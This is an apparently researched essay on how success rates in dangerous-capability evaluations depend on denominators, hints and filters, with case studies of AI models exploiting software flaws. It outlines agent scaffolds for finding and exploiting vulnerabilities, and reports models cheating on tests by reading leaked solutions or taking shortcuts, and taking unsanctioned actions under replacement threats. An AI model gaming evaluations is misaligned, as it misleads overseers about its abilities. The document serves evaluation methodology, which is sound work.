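# Choosing denominators and conditions when reporting dangerous capability evaluations

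## What a success rate in a capability test measures

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make serious harm easier, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a pathogen. Testers have the system try each task in a set several times and usually report a success rate. The rate depends on how capable the system is, but also on which tries the testers count and what help they gave, so two careful teams can report very different figures from the same results.

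Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, or autonomous AI research, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The tests measure what a system can do when somebody is trying to make it perform. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity, which is how likely the system is to use the ability, as a separate thing to assess.

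AI companies run these evaluations on their own models, and governments run them too. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems, the most capable of their day, since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works on test methods and asked for comments on a draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The network's guidance for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

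The results matter because several developers have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability they regard as intolerable without extra safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of increasingly expensive tests. A developer may start by comparing a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already judged safe. If that comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a skill that experts consider the bottleneck in an attack, such as laboratory technique. If the model seems able to supply that skill, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack, with novices working with and without the model.

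*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework that follows much the same pattern. The company runs preliminary tests, then in-depth tests if the preliminary ones cannot rule out the ability, and then decides whether the model has reached the threshold. Safeguards depend on that decision, so a company may release a model with too little protection if the measured rate is too low, or tightly restrict a harmless model if it is too high.

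### The parts of a test

A task is one problem, such as "read the password file on this machine", with a fixed starting point and a rule for grading the outcome. An attempt, or run, is one try by the model at one task, from a fresh start. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) call a task an "instance" and an attempt a "sample" in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Because terms vary, it helps to check whether a reported count refers to tasks or attempts.

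A language model only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, also called a harness, which is software that passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output, keeps a record of what has happened and lets the model take the next step. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 coding tasks under two scaffolds. The model solved 48.8% under its maker's scaffold and 50.0% under a general-purpose one, but the gap varied by task type. The maker's scaffold was 9 points behind on the 61 tasks drawn from real software projects and about 24 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data and presents it as a pattern for others to retest. If the pattern holds up, the overall scores were close because of how many tasks of each type happened to be in the pool.

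Elicitation means getting a model's best performance by rewording the instructions, adding tools, allowing more computing or training the model further. Too little elicitation hides abilities. Testers can also overstate abilities if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later report, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep separate tasks for tuning and for the final score. How much elicitation is enough depends on who the attacker is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave a framework it quoted half marks on this point because the company listed elicitation methods without tying them to the effort that likely attackers would make.

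A hint is information about the task that an unaided attacker would have to find, such as the location of a flaw, a plan of attack or part of the solution code. A refusal is an attempt in which the model declines the task because of its safeguards, which are the measures its developer has put in place to prevent misuse. A refusal is evidence that the safeguards work, but it does not show whether the model could have done the task.

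### One set of results, six rates

Suppose a team writes 20 hacking tasks and gives a model 10 attempts at each, for 200 attempts in all. Five of the tasks are impossible to solve because of faults such as a server that never starts, so all 50 attempts at them fail. That leaves 150 attempts at 15 working tasks. The testing software crashes in 10 of these attempts, and the model refuses in 20. Of the remaining 120 attempts, 60 are recorded as successes. The team then reads the logs and finds that the model cheated in 15 of the 60, for instance by opening a solution file left on the machine by mistake. The other 45 successes are legitimate and come from 12 of the 15 working tasks.

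| Calculation | Rate | Question the rate answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60/200 | 30% | How often did a planned attempt end in a recorded success? |
| 60/150 | 40% | How often did an attempt at a working task end in a recorded success? |
| 60/120 | 50% | How often did the model score on a working task when the software held up and it agreed to try? |
| 45/200 | 22.5% | How often did a planned attempt end in a genuine solution? |
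| 12/20 | 60% | For what share of all the tasks did ten attempts produce at least one genuine solution? |
| 12/15 | 80% | For what share of the working tasks did ten attempts produce at least one genuine solution? |

All six rates are calculated correctly. The 30% is the all-attempts rate, successes divided by every attempt the team planned, and the 22.5% is the same rate with cheating scored as failure. The 40% and 50% are conditional success rates, computed only over attempts that meet a stated condition. For an attacker who gets one try, with the model refusing as it did in the test, 22.5% is probably too low, because five broken servers in a laboratory are not evidence about servers elsewhere. Successes without cheating on working tasks come to 45/150, which is also 30%. This matches the first row of the table only because counting cheats as successes happens to offset including the broken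 tasks. A reader who sees "30%" without the counts cannot tell which calculation produced it.

A success rate on 20 tasks can describe performance on those tasks or on the wider population of tasks like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Extra attempts at each task can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but they do much less to improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with simulated data for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, where the average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 7.3. Neither calculation corrects for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

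### Repeated attempts

The 60% and 80% count tasks, and credit a task if any of its ten attempts succeeded. The general form of this measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at a task has a pass@12 of about 72% on that task, because the probability that it fails twelve times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 0.28.

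In practice nobody knows p. It is tempting to put the observed success rate into the formula, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer. Their method is to run n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. The last step is to average over tasks.

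If the model solved a task once in ten attempts, 126 of the 252 ways to pick five attempts miss the one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The shortcut formula would give 41%. When k equals n, the only possible group contains all the attempts, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. The 60% and 80% in the table are pass@10 estimates calculated this way. The same formula cannot estimate pass@12 from only ten attempts per task.

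Pass@10 has to be calculated for each task before averaging, because tasks differ in difficulty. Putting the invented example's overall honest rate of 22.5% into the shortcut formula gives a pass@10 of 92%. The model actually solved 60% of the tasks in ten attempts, because it never found an honest solution to eight of the twenty.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the estimator assumes independent attempts and a reasonably large n relative to k. Attempts are independent in a laboratory where each one starts afresh, but probably not outside it. An intruder's second try is harder if the first set off an alarm, and easier if the intruder learned from the failure.

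Reporting pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues' coding model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt each. With a hundred attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the grading tests picked out a correct program, but 44.5% when the researchers had to submit one program without seeing the tests and chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. A person breaking into a network generally knows at once whether the break-in worked. A novice with a hundred different protocols for growing a virus may not know which is right, which makes a high pass@k much less useful to them.

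Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, rather than at least one. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced the measure. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. The unbiased estimate for a task with c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k). A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a one in a trillion chance of succeeding in all of twelve independent attempts.

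Current models show a wide gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts, averaged over tasks, was 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on this stricter measure, at 47.53%. A business that wants an agent to handle refunds should look at the stricter measure. For misuse, the looser measure is usually more relevant, because an attacker who can retry at little expense needs only one success. This doesn't apply to attacks in which a failure is expensive or exposes the attacker.

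### Conditions and how often they hold

A test with a hint shows what happens when the attacker has the hint. An overall estimate of risk also needs the share of attackers who have it. The law of total probability combines the two:

P(success) = Σ P(success | condition) × P(condition)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over conditions that cover every case without overlap. Suppose a model breaks in on 60% of attempts with a hint and on 5% without, and that 10% of attackers have the hint. The overall rate is 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.105, or 10.5%. With the same two measured rates, the overall rate would be 32.5% if half of attackers had the hint and about 5.6% if 1% did.

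Testers measure the first factor in each product. They set the condition's frequency when they design the test, often at 100%. Its frequency in the world depends on attackers and is usually unknown.

The same calculation applies to the mix of tasks. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts at one task and 80% at another. The agent scores 35% if the harder task makes up three quarters of the mix, and 65% if the easier task does.

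*Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of when models take unsanctioned actions, varied twelve features of its scenarios and explicitly gave more weight to the values the researchers expected to provoke misbehaviour. A threat to replace the model, for instance, had a 50% chance of appearing in any scenario that allowed for one. The researchers recorded unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of 628,653 attempts, but different weights would have produced a different percentage. They note that no choice of weights is canonical, because even equal weights depend on which options researchers include.

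Every reported success rate in a capability test depends on the test's set-up. A team that gives the model no hints still chooses a version of the model, a scaffold, a set of tools, a level of defence for the target and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. Even the success rate across all attempts holds only under those choices.

Conditional rates can still settle a question about risk, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. In the example above, the overall rate must lie between 5% and 60%, whatever share of attackers know where the flaw is. If a model almost always fails even when told where the flaw is, evaluators don't need to find out how many attackers know. But a low success rate shows low risk only if the test drew out the model's full ability, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*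 concluded in 2025 that tests in general could not yet rule out a harmful capability.

### Filters applied after the attempt

Testers set hints, tools and budgets before the model starts, so how an attempt goes cannot affect whether it belongs in the "with a hint" group. The labels "completed", "not refused" and "did not cheat" can be assigned only after the attempt ends. Whatever led to a label may also have affected the attempt's chance of success, and in that case excluding attempts by label causes selection bias by changing the mix of those that remain.

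The 50% in the invented example comes from dropping 30 attempts that ended in a crash or a refusal. Using it to estimate how the model does on working tasks assumes that those 30 would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 120, which would add 15 successes. The rate over all 150 attempts would be 40% if none of the 30 would have succeeded and 60% if all of them would have, and the 120 finished attempts don't show which assumption is right.

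Evaluators can often find the cause of a crash. In *Propensity Inference*, about 6% of samples failed to complete. *Propensity Inference* traced over 95% of the errors to outside infrastructure and found that they came in bursts during which every new run failed. These crashes probably happened before the model had produced anything, so leaving them out should do little harm.

Slow attempts are a bigger problem. A spending limit halted Arjmandi's study partway, and for four of the six set-ups the success rates at that point were about 5 percentage points higher than the final ones. This was probably because the slow attempts were still missing, though Arjmandi notes that two snapshots cannot prove it. For the weakest set-up, the interim rate was lower than the final one (10.3% against 19.7%), so even the direction of the error was hard to predict. Of the 81 attempts that ran into the 20-minute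 time limit, 22 had left behind a working solution, and counting only completed attempts would have excluded those successes.

The choice of denominator sometimes makes too little difference to change a sensible reader's view of the model. For that same weakest set-up, Arjmandi reports a success rate of 19.7% when attempts whose grading timed out are excluded, 19.2% when they count as failures, and 17.5% when seven attempts that never reached grading also count as failures.

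Some failed calls are hard to classify as either a crash or a failure by the model. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where language models run a simulated supply chain, one model's calls failed because of a limit on requests per minute. Seven calls to a DeepSeek model failed because it used its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer. The software at first logged all these calls as rule violations by the models. The rate limit has nothing to do with a model's ability, but running out of tokens reflects how the model used its stated budget. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a sensible rule for both situations. It counts an exhausted budget as a failure. If an attempt still can't be scored after a rerun, it calculates the summary result with that attempt as a failure for a lower bound and as a success for an upper bound. With the ten crashes in the invented example, the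 reported rate would change from 30% to a range of 30% to 35%.

Refusals are worse in this respect because a model refuses for reasons connected with the task. Leaving refusals out makes the model look more able than it is if it refuses mainly the most dangerous tasks and those are also the hardest, and less able if it refuses mainly the tasks it understands best. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, similarly notes that scores for how harmful a model's answers are cannot be read as risk, because they cover only the questions the model answered. Testing a helpful-only model, which its developer has trained or configured not to refuse, is better than filtering out refusals. The testers then set the condition before the test and have far fewer refusals to remove.

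Testers can count cheating attempts as failures or delete them, and the choice changes the success rate. Among the 120 finished attempts in the example, counting the 15 cheats as failures gives 45/120, or 37.5%, while deleting them gives 45/105, or 43%. Deletion assumes that the model would have solved those tasks honestly as often as it solved the others, which seems generous if models cheat mostly when honest work is going badly. The gap can be larger on real data. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited the 494 passing attempts out of 960 on the Frontier Science benchmark and flagged 331 of them for shortcuts, mostly involving access to a source of answers. The raw success rate is 51%, which falls to 26% if the flagged attempts are deleted and to 17% if they count as failures.

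Removing broken tasks can be either a condition or a filter, depending on how the team identifies them. If the team inspects the tasks before the test and removes five whose servers do not start, the model's results do not affect the choice. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating zero passes over many attempts as a sign that the task or its grader may be broken. That is a good reason to inspect a task, but deleting tasks on that basis alone would badly inflate the success rate. In the invented example, removing every task without an honest success would take out eight tasks, three of them sound but hard, and the model would have solved 12 out of 12.

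## Exploiting known software flaws with and without being told where they are

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an intruder can use, and an exploit is the code or steps that use it. When a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a number and a short description in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, and the software's maker issues a patch. Until a machine's owner installs the patch, the flaw on that machine is a "one-day" or "N-day". A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can read roughly where an N-day lies, but has to find a zero-day before using it. A tester who gives a model the CVE description is giving it a hint, but any real attacker can read the same description for free once the flaw is public.

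### GPT-4 and fifteen public flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 15 real flaws, 14 from the CVE database and one from an academic paper. The flaws were in websites, Python packages and software for running containers, and eight were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers left out closed-source software, which they couldn't run, and flaws they couldn't reproduce, sometimes because the CVE entry was too vague. Leaving out vaguely described flaws probably raised GPT-4's success rate when it was given descriptions, because the remaining descriptions were more helpful.

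The agent was a 91-line program that let GPT-4 use a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a code interpreter. Its prompt included instructions to be creative and not to give up. The researchers checked by hand whether each exploit had worked.

| Measure | With the CVE description | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |
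| Share of single attempts that succeeded | 40% | Not reported |
| Flaws correctly identified at least once in five attempts | Description supplied | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The 87% in the paper's abstract is a pass@5, and it is more than double the success rate of a single attempt.

Fang and colleagues estimate that an attempt costs $3.52 and a successful exploit $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. That comparison holds only when the agent is given a description of the flaw. Without descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw, so between one and five of its 75 attempts succeeded. At the same price per attempt, an exploit would cost between $53 and $264, though an expert without the description would also need more than half an hour.

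The agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five, so the fall from 13 exploited flaws to one doesn't measure only how hard flaws are to find. The agent may have identified each of the five flaws in just one or two of its five attempts at each, which would have left it few chances to exploit them. At a success rate of 40%, one attempt at each of five flaws would produce two exploits on average, so a single exploit would not be surprising. A CVE description may also contain detail that the agent's own diagnosis lacked.

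The 7% is probably also low because of the agent's design. Without a description, the agent tended to choose one type of attack and try variations on it, without going back to consider another. Fang and colleagues expected a planning step and subagents to help. I read the 7% as a lower bound on what GPT-4 could do without a description.

With only 15 flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 62% to 96% with the description and 1% to 30% without it. They don't overlap, so the gap is real even though neither figure is precise. Memory of old exploits cannot explain most of the 87% success rate with the description, since the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended. However, the agent could search the web, where someone may already have posted working exploits for some of those flaws. Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from the public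 at OpenAI's request, so outsiders could not easily repeat the test.

One percentage in the paper seems to have the wrong denominator. Fang and colleagues report that, without descriptions, the agent identified 55.6% of the 11 flaws published after the training cutoff. No whole number out of 11 gives 55.6%, but five out of nine does. The agent exploited nine of the 11 when given the descriptions, so the calculation may have left out the two it failed on.

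The 87% headline rate applies to the risk after a flaw is published but before a machine's owner installs the patch, when every attacker has the description, while the 7% rate applies to the risk from unpublished flaws. In 2024, the two rates gave reason to worry about slow patching but little reason to fear that GPT-4 would find many new flaws. Even the 7% is conditional, because every target in the test contained an exploitable flaw.

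Later surveys do not always state the condition. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reports the 87% with the qualifier "when given CVE descriptions". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the agent as exploiting 87% of the flaws autonomously, and its summary of the study mentions neither the supplied description nor the 7%. Neither survey's summary nor the original abstract mentions the five attempts.

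Newer benchmarks make the condition part of the task. According to *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw. ExploitGym tests only exploitation, and supplies a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Even with this help, and with safeguards off, the strongest model in *ExploitGym* produced working exploits for 157 of 898 flaws, or 17%. Scores on such tests have quickly become outdated. *ExploitBench* reports that agents exploited at most 13% of the web flaws in *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists CVE-Bench among the tests the company has retired because models had saturated them.

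### Claude Mythos Preview and whole codebases

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected companies and open-source developers, citing its skill at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for zero-days.

The researchers put a project and its source code in an isolated container and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then started one agent per file, highest ratings first, and essentially prompted it to find a security vulnerability. Each agent read the code, ran the program to test its suspicions, and either reported a flaw with evidence or concluded there was none. A final agent judged whether each report was real and important. The researchers did not tell the model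 where any flaw was, although the scaffold spread the search across the promising files.

Carlini and colleagues report several kinds of result, each with a different starting point and a different denominator.

| Target | What the model started with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1,000 open-source projects | One of roughly 7,000 entry points per attempt | Full control of the program's execution on 10 targets |
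| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Source code, one file per agent | Several dozen findings in about 1,000 attempts |
| Linux kernel | A list of 100 public flaws, which the model cut to 40 | Exploits for more than half of the 40 |
| Firefox 147's JavaScript engine | Flaws that an earlier Claude model had found | 181 working exploits |

A success rate of 10 in 7,000 matters because each of the ten successes was against a fully patched program, and an attacker with a budget can afford thousands of failures. On the same test, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous top model, never gained full control of a target.

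Evaluators can't report a detection rate for zero-days, because nobody knows how many flaws a system such as OpenBSD contains. They can report cost per finding instead, as long as it includes the failed attempts. The attempt that found OpenBSD's most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, cost under $50. The thousand attempts together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues note that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which attempt would succeed.

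In the Linux test, the model itself picked out the 40 flaws it thought exploitable. It succeeded on more than half, or at least 21, which is a success rate above 50% on those 40 and at least 21% on the original list. An attacker who needs any way into a Linux machine can also select the most promising flaws, so the higher figure is fair for judging that threat. A defender who wants to know how many of this year's flaws will soon have exploits should use the lower one. In a few of these cases the model referred to published walkthroughs, which is why Anthropic put more weight on zero-days.

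The Firefox figure changes most when examined closely. *Firefox 147*, part of an online transcription of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, describes a test of 50 crash categories with five attempts at each, or 250 attempts in total. The 181 exploits are therefore a success rate of 72.4%. The model partly succeeded in another 29 attempts, which brings the rate of full or partial success to 84.0%. Opus 4.6 produced a full exploit in 0.8% of attempts.

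Almost every successful attempt, however, relied on the same two flaws. With those two removed, the rate of full exploits is 4.4%, according to *Section 3* of the transcription, while the rate of at least partial success stays at 85.2%. The 72.4% rate applies to a browser that still has both flaws, and an attacker needs only one good flaw. For a browser whose makers have already fixed the easiest flaws, 4.4% is the better guide. Both rates also come from a test program without Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attacker who has taken over part of the browser. Anthropic had attached the same caveat to Opus 4.6's earlier exploits, and called them "crude".

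### AISLE's test on isolated code

Within days of the announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. Fort is founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a company that uses a mixture of AI models to find and fix software flaws. He cut out the relevant function from the code behind flaws that Anthropic had publicised and asked other models to assess it for vulnerabilities. The models had no tools and answered in a single reply.

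The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gives a remote attacker full control of a file server. Mythos Preview had found and exploited it after scanning hundreds of files over several hours. All eight models that Fort tested identified the flaw when shown the isolated function, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The same eight did much worse on the subtler OpenBSD bug. One recovered the whole chain of reasoning and another recovered most of it, while a third model labeled the code robust.

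The article spread widely, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the security expert Bruce Schneier and the commentators Gary Marcus and Cal Newport among those who quoted it. The essay objects that the models were given a lot of help. Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to looking for a needle in a couple of straws instead of a haystack.

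It is possible to be more exact about what the isolation removes. An attack that starts from a whole codebase succeeds only if the attacker looks at the right function, recognises the flaw, picks it out from the false leads and turns it into a working exploit. The chance of success is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(attack) = P(look) × P(recognise | look) × P(pick out | recognise) × P(exploit | pick out)

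Fort measured the second factor, since giving the models the function set the first to 1. His prompts also explained that the input came from the network and, in some tests, suggested thinking about numbers that wrap around. He concedes that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in an autonomous scan. He argues that a good scaffold narrows the code down anyway, as Anthropic's does when it ranks files. He is partly right, but he used the known location of the flaw to choose the function. Anthropic's scaffold relies on the model's own judgement and narrows a project only to files, which can each contain many functions.

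The fourth factor went untested too. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's defences were missing and asked how they would exploit the flaw. Their plans were sensible, but nobody ran them, and none included Mythos Preview's technique of splitting an oversized attack across several network requests.

### False alarms on sound code

A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the patched FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. This prompted Fort to add a test, two days after the announcement, that gave several models both the flawed and the patched versions, mostly three times each.

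Every model recognised the flaw in every run. On the patched code, the six models with three runs each raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. A seventh model raised one in its only run, bringing the total to 13 of 19, or 68%. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right about the patched code in all three runs. This is weak evidence that it does better, because a model that raises false alarms 60% of the time would still pass three runs about 6% of the time, and all the runs used the same function.

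Three rates are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of flawed functions that the model flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound functions that it flags, so measuring it requires testing on sound functions. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are actually flawed, and it depends on both the model and how rare flaws are.

Suppose a project has 10,000 functions and ten contain a flaw. A model that flags all ten, and wrongly flags two thirds of the others, raises about 6,670 alarms, of which one in 667 is real. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the ten real ones. Fort's 68% probably overstates the rate on ordinary code, because a patched function looks very like the flawed one and the prompt's wording encouraged the model to find something. But it is still far too high for his recommended plan of running cheap models over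 everything, unless another part of the system removes the errors. Fort draws the same conclusion and takes it as support for his view that the system around the model is what matters.

False reports of flaws take up software maintainers' time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) notes that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem", while checking a plausible but wrong report is slow.

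Anthropic's accuracy figures use reports as the denominator. All 112 Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 found and Anthropic sent to Mozilla proved real. Those were memory errors, for which a standard tool can confirm a crash automatically, removing most false alarms before anyone sends a report. Carlini and colleagues say they lose that near-perfect check for flaws in a program's logic, such as a way around a login page. They also report that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed reports. That is encouraging for the reports that reached a reviewer, but it doesn't estimate how often the model flags sound code.

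### What each side can claim

Fort's test supports only the narrow conclusion that recognising a simple flaw in code somebody has already picked out doesn't require a model like Mythos Preview. For harder flaws, success varies by model, and a well-known model may still fail. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in tests by a separate team, Vidoc, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none.

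Fort's wider claim that "the moat is the system, not the model" suits his company, AISLE, which sells the system and can use anyone's model. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* repeats the eight-out-of-eight result to make that case to customers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it was introducing a new product.

AISLE has better evidence than the tests on isolated functions. Fort says its system has found over 180 CVEs in more than 30 projects, and in the LessWrong comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* he distinguishes this record from his "toy experiments" with tiny models. The record shows that searching whole codebases doesn't require Mythos Preview, but not that tiny models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's.

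Anthropic can claim that one model, with a simple scaffold and no human help, went from source code to working exploit on some very well-tested software, and that it did much better than Opus 4.6 on the same tests. It did not show that the model is better at finding flaws than every other company's system. A fair comparison would run the model and its competitors on the same complete codebases with the same budget, and count missed flaws and false alarms as well as successes.

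Evidence from outside the two companies suggests that AI-assisted flaw-finding is having an effect, regardless of who is responsible for it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the number of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

### GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets toward exploiting a flaw it has been told about. The benchmark uses 41 public flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch, compiled versions from before and after the fix, and debugging tools. It doesn't receive a working exploit, although many patches include a test that triggers part of the problem.

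The benchmark awards up to 16 flags. The first are for running the patched lines and causing a crash, and the top one is for making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that all nine models they tested reached the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, which takes little skill when the patch is provided. Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18, counting a flaw if any of three attempts succeeded. None of the eight publicly available models achieved code execution under the same basic set-up.

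This is also the fourth factor missing from the AISLE argument. Knowing where the flaws were was not enough for Kimi K2.6, a later version of a model Fort had praised. It triggered 16 of them but could not turn any into even the first building block of an exploit.

Four months later OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. The score pools five attempts at each flaw. The model gets full credit for a flaw if any attempt achieves code execution, and otherwise gets credit for the share of the 16 flags collected across the five attempts. A perfect score therefore means at least one success in five attempts on each of the 41 flaws, so the success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Mythos Preview's 18 came from three attempts on different infrastructure, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but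 two extra attempts are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Supplying the patch is realistic for N-days, because attackers can read patches too. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on flaws published after the models' training data ended, in which Mythos produced its first proof-of-concept exploit for a Windows kernel flaw within 31 minutes. Lee and Brumley nonetheless warn against treating ExploitBench scores as the success rate of real attacks. The benchmark leaves out the work of making an exploit reliable on an unknown version and hiding it from security software. OpenAI notes that it also tests V8 without the rest of the browser.

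OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the 100% result, meaning that Astra may have seen some of these old flaws in training. In one case, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different public flaw in the same old version of V8, used that one to run its code, and received full credit. The second flaw would work just as well for an attacker targeting an out-of-date browser, but the result doesn't show that Astra can exploit the flaw it was given. ExploitGym avoids this problem by having a judge confirm that the exploit used the intended flaw.

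To avoid contamination, OpenAI built a second set from V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says there were 20, all of high severity. The system card's text gives no percentage for the result, only that Astra achieved code execution at "much higher" rates than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, while using far fewer tokens. This is good evidence that Astra's lead over Sol does not come from memory, but it does not show how far below 100% Astra falls on flaws it cannot have seen. During the test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, so here too some of its success came from flaws other than the ones supplied.

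OpenAI's decision to classify Astra as "Critical" for cyber risk partly depends on its ability to find flaws, which other tests in the card measure but these two sets do not. One test used 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems, all but one with flaws that were still zero-days. Given the source code but no description of the flaw, Astra succeeded on 10 targets and Sol on one. In longer trials, Astra attacked a browser and an operating system while experts supervised it without giving it ideas. It broke into a browser build in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It gained full privileges on the operating system in less than 12 hours. Two targets are too few to give a useful success rate, but the two successes show that Astra can find and exploit flaws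 without being told where they are.

Irregular, an outside testing company, had Astra find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware without internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts did see Astra succeed against a browser's official release, possibly because they had given it web access and up to 64 subagents.

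## OpenAI's o3 on a simulated network: no help, hints, and partial solution code

Breaking into an organisation usually takes a chain of steps across several machines, and tests on single flaws can't show whether a model can link them. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a test of that ability, called Cyber Range, in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the safety report for two reasoning models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for testing attacks. OpenAI treated o3's failures as evidence that it was not dangerous. Both models are now far behind GPT-6 Astra, but developers still argue that way.

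### Two networks and three amounts of help

The first scenario imitated a small online retailer. The model started with control of one Linux machine inside the network, and its goal was to reach sensitive data in cloud storage. On the intended path, it would find a server used for building software, take an administrator's password from it and log in to the shop's website. It would then exploit a publicly documented flaw to run its own commands on the web server, where it would find the credentials for the cloud storage.

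The second scenario was easier by design. It had two Linux machines, a password left in a plain text file, and a flaw in a custom program that let an ordinary user gain full control of the second machine (privilege escalation).

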